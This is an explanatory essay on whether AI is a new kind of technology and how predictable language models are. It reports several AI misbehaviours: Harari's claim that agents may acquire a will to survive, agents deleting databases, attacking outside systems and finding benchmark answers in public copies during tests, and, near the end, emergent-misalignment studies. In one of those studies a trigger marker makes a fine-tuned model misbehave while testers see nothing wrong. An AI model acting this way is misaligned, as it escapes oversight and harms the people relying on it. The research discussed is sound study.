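The description fits a chatbot better than it fits an AI agent. An agent receives new information from outside its training text, acts on it and changes course. These abilities cover part of the list, though people still set the task. Training has also moved beyond human writing. Cotra describes developers using reinforcement learning across as many fields as they can. In this method, a system practises tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success, so what the model learns is not simply a summary of what people wrote. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that they expected models to find unnoticed connections in existing knowledge, and that the disproof may be one of these. But a programming agent that tries a repair,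 reads the error message and tries a different one does something no library catalogue does, even if its output depends on code that programmers wrote.

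## The case that AI differs in kind

People who say that AI is no longer a tool often mean several things at once. *AI futures* (2026) summarizes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI has agency because it doesn't always do what its creators ask, and adds that nobody who starts a conversation with a chatbot knows in advance what it will say. But unpredictability alone doesn't show agency, since dice are also unpredictable and don't decide anything.

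The case that AI differs in kind includes four distinct arguments. The argument from agency is that AI makes decisions. The argument from opacity is that nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. The argument from unpredictability is that even its makers cannot say beforehand what a new model will be able to do. The argument from substitution is that AI does the thinking that earlier machines left to people. Each rests on different facts, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

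### Agency

Harari gave the best-known version of this argument at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. In the session *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. He described AI as a knife that makes this decision itself and can also invent new kinds of knives.

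Harari set out the argument in his book *Nexus* (2024). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema magazine interview about the book, he pointed out that people with a printing press still decide what to print, and people with an atom bomb still decide which cities to bomb. He argued that AI starts to make such decisions itself. In a short essay, *Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. His argument therefore depends on the claims that no earlier invention could make decisions or produce ideas, and that AI does both. From these he concludes that people may lose control of AI in a way they could not lose control of a press.

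Harari's main evidence is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies set these algorithms to keep people on the site longer, and the algorithms learned that posts that stir up hate, fear and greed do this best. He stresses that nobody at the companies had asked the algorithms to promote hate.

In this example, the algorithm chose how to pursue a goal set by the company, more time on the site. In its newsletter essay *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, the company Electe objects that outrage was only a means to revenue, that people chose revenue in a meeting, and that calling the algorithm an agent excuses them. A knife that commits murder, by contrast, would be choosing its own goal. Pope Francis drew the line more carefully when he used the same comparison at the G7 summit in June 2024. In the Vatican's text of the speech (2024), he says that a simple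 tool like a knife is under its user's control, while AI can make choices independent of the person "in order to achieve the intended goal". Harari's evidence supports this version of the comparison better than his own. Francis still called AI a tool, though almost one of its own kind.

Harari also made a stronger claim, telling the Davos audience that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which would be a goal that nobody gave them. Tests of AI agents and the incidents of 2026 are relevant to that claim, unlike social media algorithms.

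Machines have been choosing how to carry out tasks for decades. Trading programs buy and sell shares without asking anyone, and in August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes by sending unintended orders. Bureaucracies also make decisions that no individual chose. When a clerk refuses a loan because the applicant's form gives too low a score, nobody who looked at that applicant chose the result. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Harari's *Nexus* itself dates the change to computers in general, which have developed since the 1940s. But if computers have been making decisions for that long, there are eighty years of experience to consult, and history is a better guide than Harari allows.

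A defender can answer that people wrote the rules the trading program and the clerk followed, and an investigator can read those rules, whereas nobody wrote the rules inside a language model. This difference is real, but it belongs to the argument from opacity.

Even when AI clearly takes part in a decision, it can be hard to say who made it. Harari describes two accounts of how the Israeli army chose targets in Gaza. In one, officers bombed what the software selected, with very little review. In the other, the software flagged a building and analysts examined the evidence before anyone fired. He is not sure which to believe and suspects that practice varied during the war. The software could be the same in both accounts, and how much it decided would depend on how much time and attention people gave to checking its output.

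Harari's case would be weaker if AI agents with wide freedom had a record of keeping to the goals people gave them, stopping when told to, and changing goals when instructed. It would be stronger if agents kept pursuing goals that no person had asked for.

Harari illustrates the danger with the traditional story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were weak and divided, and took the country. At the World Economic Forum session, Harari complains that leaders understand this danger with mercenaries but not with AI. If he is right, AI poses a danger that earlier machines did not but hired soldiers did, and leaders should study hired armies and palace coups more than steam engines.

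### Opacity

The classic statement of the argument from opacity is *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They contrast language models with print. Printing let scholars share and repeat each other's findings, and Enlightenment science advanced in steps that people could test and teach. A language model starts with the answer, which it produces within seconds, and nobody knows exactly which sources and reasons lie behind it. The three argue that people gain knowledge this way but not understanding.

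Their contrast confuses the process that produced an answer with the reasons that support it. Readers of Newton could check his proofs without knowing what went on in his head. A mathematician can likewise check a language model's proof line by line, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein shape. Harari makes a related point at Davos when he asks his listeners to notice the next word that comes into their minds and say where it came from.

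The contrast with print therefore also assumes that people will rely on answers they cannot independently check. The risk of doing so was easy to show in 2023, when Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were made up. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so readers have more to check. But a forecast for ten years ahead, or a judgement that a borrower will default, cannot be checked this way when someone has to act on it. In those cases the reasons behind the answer matter, and the contrast with print holds.

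Thought Economics quotes Huttenlocher saying that there has never really been a technology like AI, and then immediately calling the movable-type press its closest analogy. The two remarks are compatible, because the press can be the nearest precedent for a large change in how people acquire knowledge and still be a poor precedent for whether they can check that knowledge.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his argument on how developers make AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, he writes that a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, and the model's internal mechanisms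 form during training.

Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His own footnote lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. None of these is a manufactured product, so his claim about technology could still hold. Aspirin is a stronger counterexample, because Bayer began selling it in 1899 and nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971. Farmers also bred wheat and sheepdogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Breeding resembles training quite closely, because the breeder sets the conditions and keeps what works. The idea of such a machine is not new either. When Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, he allowed for one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how.

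These precedents have a narrow range of uses. Aspirin has only a few, so trials can cover most of them, and a sheepdog herds sheep. People use language models for almost any task that involves text, and no trial covers them all. According to Amodei, this is why many high-stakes financial and safety-critical businesses do not use the models, because nobody can fully set limits on what the models do and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

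Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people cannot understand. The suspicion is fair, since Amodei sells AI. But his admission also drives away customers, and other researchers can check it.

Researchers could refute the argument from opacity if, for most of a leading model's behaviour, they could explain from its inner workings why it gave the answers it did and predict what it would do once they altered those workings. So far they have traced a few of the steps behind such answers. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Kissinger and his co-authors expected the mystery to challenge people indefinitely, but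 if Amodei is right, opacity will have been a stage in the technology's development.

### Unpredictability

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training. They know beforehand that training will make it better at predicting text, but the penalty that guides training doesn't measure skill at translation, chemistry or deceit. Kissinger and his co-authors describe the ability to write humanlike text as an almost accidental discovery, and say that generative systems have capabilities unknown to their inventors. Developers find failures the same way. Amodei writes that experiment is the only way to discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

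The argument's two premises are that developers cannot work out a model's abilities before they train it, and that their tests cover too few of its possible uses to reveal them all. By contrast, engineers calculate what load a bridge will bear before they build it, and load is most of what anyone needs to know about a bridge.

In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Jerome Ravetz, Lukas Zumbrunn and Rafael Ramirez, all affiliated with Oxford University, compare runaway technologies to the goats that people brought to islands, which went wild and destroyed the vegetation. They offer printing as a precedent. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books. Some sixty years later, cheap pamphlets carried Martin Luther's writings across Germany, and printing helped to cause an upheaval that its early users could neither predict nor contain. But, as with cars, the surprises came from what people did with the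 machine, and the press printed only what printers had set in type.

Harari makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI. In a conversation with the podcaster Rich Roll, transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that a coffee machine is an AI if it invents a drink no human had thought of and makes a cup unasked. He calls such a machine unpredictable "by definition", and he told Noema that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it is not AI. But a definition cannot serve as evidence. If researchers learned to forecast everything language models do, the models would no longer fit Harari's definition, even though they had not changed. His condition is also very easy to meet, because nobody can anticipate everything a large ordinary program will do either, which is why software companies keep issuing fixes.

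A useful test of the argument from unpredictability has to state what someone is trying to predict. The argument would be seriously weakened if developers published a list of what a new model would be able to do and how it would fail before training it, and independent testers later found few surprises. An accurate forecast of the model's average exam score would weaken it much less, because the argument is about particular abilities and failures.

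### Substitution

According to the argument from substitution, earlier machines took over muscle, copying or calculation and left the thinking to people, while AI does the thinking itself. The think tank Brookings contrasts AI with Gutenberg's press, which released information that priests and rulers had kept to themselves. AI, it argues, replaces "the linear process of human cognition" with software that finds patterns and reaches conclusions.

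Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, accept that AI is a general-purpose technology but would rather call it a "General Purpose Cognitive Technology". They think writing is a better precedent than the steam engine, though writing stores thoughts whereas AI can generate new ones. One of their examples is a test in which an AI system looked for risks in nondisclosure agreements. It was 94 per cent accurate and took 26 seconds, while twenty experienced lawyers averaged 85 per cent and 92 minutes.

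Fang and his co-authors also write their idea as an equation:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

P is the amount of mental work that people get done, C is their mental capacity, K is the knowledge they can access, E is their effort, and A is everything else, such as institutions. The exponents add up to one and set how much each factor counts. Writing and printing increased K. AI, they argue, multiplies C and E, and they call the result a revolution if the gain passes some threshold.

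The equation does not establish a difference in kind. Suppose each exponent is one third. A press that gives people eight times as much knowledge then doubles their output, because the cube root of eight is two. An AI that doubles their capacity and quadruples their effort also doubles their output. In both cases, a small increase in human ability adds twice as much output as it did before, and a press that was important enough would also pass the threshold. The equation also gives zero output if C is zero, so people stay indispensable however good the AI becomes.

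A second formula in the same paper comes closer to what people fear. It divides mental work into tasks and assigns each to either a person or AI. It reserves no tasks for people, so if AI does them all, people contribute nothing. Fang and colleagues still conclude that AI's promise lies in complementing human abilities, which fits the first formula but does not follow from the second.

Earlier machines also took over some of people's thinking. Before electronic computers, "computer" was the job title of people who did arithmetic all day. That work counted as thinking, and a machine took it over. A machine that took over nearly all mental work would be new, so the argument is best understood as a claim about a threshold, like the one in The Economist's column.

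Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, wondered whether people would still value human work. She noted that people enjoy the Olympics even though machines are faster than sprinters, and said she would still prefer Harari's books to ones written by AI. Harari asked whether she would follow a human financial consultant with a life story or an AI with no life story but better advice. Both have a point, since people can enjoy watching human sprinters and still choose the faster option when they need something delivered.

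Pay and employment will eventually show whether the argument from substitution is right. If people's work keeps its value in occupations where AI already does the thinking well, the argument is wrong, or at least premature. Narayanan's account of software engineers, who still decide what to build and answer for the result, is some evidence against it. The argument would be stronger if firms stopped needing people for those tasks too.

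### "First in history" and false security

Claims that AI is the first of its kind are easy to make, because every invention is the first of something. In 2023 Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023), but a year later he said it was not a tool. People who insist that AI is new also often cite precedents for it, including mercenaries, plants, writing and the printing press.

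*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) disputes such claims, arguing that history offers no true singularities, only rapid shifts that people could still govern. But its list of the closest cases includes the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people and went largely ungoverned.

In October 2026, Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* reported an argument by Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford and used to work at the White House National Security Council. She argues that comparisons with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet give people a false sense of security by making them feel they already know how to handle such a change. She points to AI's speed, scale, persistence and economic impact, and to the problem of accountability. Most of these are differences of degree, but they could be enough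 to make the comparisons misleading. If a government takes five years to write a rule and the technology changes every few months, the fact that electricity also needed rules is little reassurance.

In Rosen's most alarming example, which she describes as recent news, American forces were ready to board a ship that supposedly carried nuclear material, risking a clash with China, when they realized that AI had invented the intelligence behind the operation. If the story is accurate, it has a precedent. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A person caught the error both times, but that is reassuring only as long as people have the time and authority to object.

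Her warning applies to people who use history to reassure. History also offers alarming examples, such as leaded petrol and the fate of craftsmen in the early Industrial Revolution. Comparisons create false security when people choose only the reassuring ones.

### Which arguments stand alone, and what they support

The argument from substitution depends least on the others. A model that was fully transparent, behaved exactly as its makers forecast and acted only when asked might still do an accountant's job. Kissinger and his co-authors similarly concede that even fully interpretable and accurate models would leave problems such as students cheating, and that people who rely on machines may lose some of their own abilities.

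Opacity and unpredictability can each occur without the other. For seventy years nobody knew how aspirin worked, but its effects were fairly predictable. Amodei's footnote also mentions cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a few simple rules. Anyone can follow each step, but often the only way to learn how a pattern will develop is to run the rules. Language models might likewise become transparent and still surprise people. Amodei's worry about safety depends on both properties, because he wants to look inside the models to foresee harmful behaviour that tests would miss. If tests caught all of it, opacity would matter mainly to scientists, and to lawyers in fields such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

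The argument from agency needs the most support from the other arguments. If the owner of Harari's knife could foresee everything it would decide, the knife would be an ordinary appliance with a known defect. Someone would still have to settle who is responsible for a choice that no person made, but courts already face that question with trading programs and guard dogs.

The arguments also lead to different policies. The argument that AI has agency supports keeping certain decisions for people. Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Sunday Examiner's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* quotes him as saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Harari, who compares AI development to pressing a car's accelerator before learning to use the brakes, wants governments to decide now whether AIs may become legal persons.

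The opacity of AI models is mainly a reason for more research. Amodei wants companies to put more money into interpretability and governments to make them disclose their safety practices, but he thinks it is too early to require any particular method of looking inside a model. He also favours export controls on chips to China, which he hopes would give researchers an extra year or two. Opacity alone does not justify those controls, because the proposal also assumes that the leading countries would use their lead to be cautious. Kissinger and his co-authors place more emphasis on education, so that people learn to challenge a model's answers.

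If AI's unpredictability is the problem, governments have reason to require tests before and after release. They also have reason to follow Rosen's advice to gain visibility into companies' unreleased models and hire people who can assess them. But unpredictability is also a reason to build resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A reader could accept that AI is new in this respect and still support many of the policies favored by people who call it a normal technology.

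These measures would do little for a translator who loses her work to a well-understood and well-behaved model. Substitution calls for changes in schooling and retraining, and perhaps in how a country shares its income. Fortune (2026), in an article on Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, notes that he has warned for years about both AI that escapes human control and widespread job losses. Progress on control could make job losses worse, because firms will hand more work to a model they can trust.

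## How far the outputs of language models can be predicted

The remark that nobody who starts a conversation with a chatbot knows in advance what it will say is about a single answer. Kissinger and his co-authors meant something else when they wrote of capabilities unknown to a system's inventors. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will misread a prescription is asking about neither. The word "unpredictable" covers at least five questions:

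- what a model will write in reply to one particular prompt
- whether an agent that gets the same task twice will produce the same result
- how often a model will succeed or fail over many uses
- what the next model will be able to do
- how training or success on one kind of task carries over to others

The evidence gives a different answer to each.

### Chance in a single answer

For each next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax. In the documentation of the French developer Mistral, the probability of token i is

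e^(yᵢ/T) / (e^(y₁/T) + e^(y₂/T) + … + e^(yₙ/T))

Here yᵢ is the token's score, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and e is about 2.718. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are about 66, 24 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 86, 12 and 2 per cent. Lowering the temperature further makes the highest-scoring token still more probable. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software usually just picks the token with the highest score.

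The chance that two runs will match falls quickly as the number of random choices grows. If this same choice occurs at ten points in an answer, two runs will pick the same token at all ten about one time in a thousand at temperature 1, and about six times in a hundred at temperature 0.5. Real answers have hundreds of tokens, though at many of them one candidate is almost certain.

Developers add this kind of chance on purpose, and they can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic warns programmers that even then its models' results will not be fully deterministic, meaning that the same input will not always give the same output. Developers can also fix the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers, but in *Content generation parameters* Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to give the same response.

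Horace He explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. He showed that the main cause of varying answers could not be the one many engineers assumed, which was that the thousands of small processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. When he ran the same large multiplication on the same chip a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit.

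A language model's answer to the same prompt can vary with how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its programs divide up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. This changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. The difference seldom matters, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and that token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

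To see how much this mattered, Horace He gave a large Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". He then rewrote the programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand answers came out the same.

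The fix slows models down. In a test with a smaller model, a thousand answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the best version of the repaired software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running models, has since reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent, and concludes that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem". The Chinese developer DeepSeek built exact repeatability into every part of its fourth-generation model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the added overhead in generating text as negligible. According to *Vosti* (2026), several systems that serve customers offered repeatable modes by September 2026.

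A company can now make a model give the same answer twice if it is willing to pay for the extra computing, but *LLM-42* (2026) is less optimistic about how much this slows a server. In its test, a single request that needed an exactly repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower programs and cut the server's output by 56 per cent, which slowed service for every other customer. Faster programs would take extensive work for each model and each type of chip, and *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why companies used repeatable modes mostly for debugging and verification. But the 56 per cent figure dates from January and comes from early versions of the repaired programs. *LLM-42* also offers a method that uses less computing, which checks only the answers that need to be repeatable and redoes them where necessary.

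However, someone who wants to know what a perfectly repeatable model will write still has to run it, as with a cellular automaton. The guarantee of repeatability also covers only the same prompt on the same hardware and software, so it no longer applies if the user adds a comma. Removing randomness from a model makes it easier to test and debug and lets an investigator reproduce a harmful answer, but it does not help anyone predict the answer to an untried prompt.

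### Whether agents get the same result twice

For an agent, the exact words matter less than the result, such as whether a customer gets a refund. The fullest study of this is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University. Two of them defend the tool view discussed above. The researchers argue that a success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. They divide reliability into four dimensions, an approach borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, and measure these with twelve metrics.

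| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Result; kinds of action taken; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Does it withstand small changes? | Accuracy after tool failures; after changes in data formats; after rewording of the instruction |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? | Match on average; ability to tell successes from failures; a score that combines the two |
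| Safety | Does it keep to its limits? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations that occur |

The team ran each agent five times on each task from two collections, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They set the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it, so sampling accounts for less of the variation than it would in normal use.

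Their score for the consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Early versions of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any task on which the runs did not all have the same result. Four readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it.

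Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected figures for 15 agents. Their scores for consistent results range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs of each task, this means two runs of the same task ended differently about 8 per cent of the time for the most consistent agent and 28 per cent for the least consistent. Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7 per cent of its tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the others, because it failed consistently.

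Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose one agent succeeds at each task 70 per cent of the time, and each run is independent of the others. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 49 per cent of the time and both fail 9 per cent of the time, so they will give the same result only 58 per cent of the time. Another agent might solve the same 70 per cent of tasks on every run and always fail the rest. An employer could learn which tasks not to give it.

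Long tasks are harder still. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, and any mistake ruins the job, it will finish a job of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get 99.9 per cent of steps right. Actual agents can do better. For example, a programming agent that runs its tests can find and repair its mistakes. More runs will also be free of mistakes if the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs.

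The Princeton team mainly concludes that agents have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. When they added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy jumped again. Reliability rose a little on the airline tasks, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, and overall reliability, which leaves out safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. How small the reliability range looks depends partly on the scale, since the best agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the worst. The lack of progress on GAIA between model generations is stronger evidence that reliability has improved only slightly.

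Most agents still performed well when a tool failed or returned data in a new format. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered performance more, and reduced the most sensitive agent's successes by about a quarter. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can do a task in more ways.

The team acknowledges that two collections of tasks are a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do, and that on each it used only one program to connect the models to their tools. It also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers, for instance by looking at public copies of the test, and had to block these routes.

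A smaller study, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), suggests that much of the variation is harmless. It examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs, such as the wording of a search. Only differences in the choice and order of tools were associated with failure. Runs tended to diverge early, and the clarity of the task's wording affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The Princeton team, by contrast, found that agents picked similar kinds of action but varied the order. The two results may both be right, since the smaller study did not cover agents that browse the web or write code, and longer, more open tasks can be approached in more ways.

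Newer models' scores also vary between attempts at the same task. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to work out how an electronic circuit behaves by experimenting on its pins and then rebuild it efficiently. Each model attempted 18 tasks twice. Without guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed five tasks both times and Claude Opus 5.5 passed six, and their two scores on a task differed by 15 or 16 percentage points on average. With guidance, the gaps shrank to 11 points for Astra and 7 for Opus. Two attempts at 18 difficult tasks are limited evidence, but they give no sign that the latest models have eliminated this variation. Some of the smallest gaps belonged to models that scored close to zero on both attempts, as with the weakest Princeton agent.

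Both sides of the wider dispute can use these findings. Firms have reason to adopt unreliable agents slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The findings also support Amodei's account of why many businesses avoid language models.

### Averages and rare failures

How often a language model will make a certain kind of error is much easier to predict than whether it will make one in its next answer. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of wrong answer with a probability of 30 per cent. A tester who runs it 10,000 times will count about 3,000 wrong answers. The standard error of the measured rate is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000, or about 0.46 percentage points, so the measured rate will be within about one percentage point of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The tester still cannot reliably predict whether the next answer will be wrong. Similarly, insurers can predict fairly well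 how many of their customers will die this year but not which ones.

This only works for events common enough to appear in the test. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 trials, but if people use the model a million times a day, it will happen about ten times a day. A tester who has seen no failures in 10,000 independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which at that level of use allows up to about 300 failures a day.

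*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the severity of agents' failures is often "heavy-tailed": most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Even an accurate average is then misleading. The Princeton team left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent should not get a high mark. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare among the leading models. Deleting a company's database and attacking an outside system during a test are examples of rare, severe failures.

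Testers can sometimes estimate a risk they have not yet seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many prompts, even where the chance was tiny. The highest probability rose in a regular pattern as they tried more prompts. By extending this pattern, they could forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method works only if testers know what kind of harm to look for and future prompts resemble those in the test.

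That last condition applies to every average. The 30 per cent in the example holds for one model, one set of prompts and one way of using it. Developers replace models every few months, customers find new uses, and rewording an instruction can by itself change an agent's success rate. An attacker is the extreme case, because he searches for the one prompt in a million that works and can then use it every time. A bank can therefore learn very little about its exposure to attackers from a failure rate measured on ordinary users.

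### What the next model will be able to do

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) makes the best-known argument that new abilities arrive without warning. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, where OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. The paper lists dozens of such abilities, and people who worried about AI took it as evidence that the next model might acquire a dangerous ability just as suddenly.

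A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the jumps came from how researchers had marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, which earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. The same multiplication makes long tasks hard for agents. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the curves for arithmetic became smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

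The reply by Schaeffer and his colleagues removed much of the mystery by showing that someone who watched the right measure could often have seen the jump coming. The practical problem remains. The jump is real for users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program that almost works is no use to someone who needs a working one. Nobody knows in advance which measure to watch for an ability that nobody has thought of testing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also found that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model predicts text well enough, even under smoother scoring.

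OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report includes both successful forecasts and a reversal of an earlier trend. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, OpenAI's engineers accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. They also correctly forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise even though it turned out badly, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

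Since then, the evidence for regular overall progress has become stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the recent pace at about 15 points a year. Projecting from GPT-5's score at that pace gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below Astra's actual score.

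The trend has also changed once already. Epoch found that progress was about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A line drawn from GPT-4 at the earlier speed would have reached only about 154 by September 2026, which is too low by most of a year's progress. An index score also does not show which particular tasks a model can do, so nobody could have predicted from a score of 167 whether Astra would be able to find a flaw in a particular piece of software.

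Experts have been bad at predicting particular AI achievements, usually because they underestimate progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind's system reached it in July 2025. In a 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

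If experts consistently guess too late, others can correct for the error, and the smooth index suggests that the experts had the means to do better. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the technology shows that some people did do better. The general pace of improvement is therefore fairly predictable over a year or two, but the date of a particular ability is much harder to predict, and no forecaster will have thought to ask about some abilities.

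### How training and success carry over

Developers who change one behaviour of a language model may not know which others will change, whereas an engineer who adjusts one part of a machine usually knows which other parts the change can affect. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or morals. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were at odds with ordinary human values, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

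The study's comparisons narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, so further training on code did not by itself cause the misbehavior. Models trained on the same flawed code also behaved normally when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaw in the code mattered less than the apparent intention behind it. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The resulting model misbehaved only when the prompt contained the marker, so a tester who did not know about it would have found nothing wrong.

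The effect was weaker in some other models, and even the affected GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, so the result does not mean that any small change may turn a model against people. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice and reckless financial tips, which shows that it does not depend on computer code. They also mention that experts surveyed before Betley and his colleagues published had not expected the finding. This is perhaps the clearest case of people failing to foresee how a model would behave even though they understood the training method well and knew exactly what went into it. Researchers can now test for the effect, but they found it by accident.

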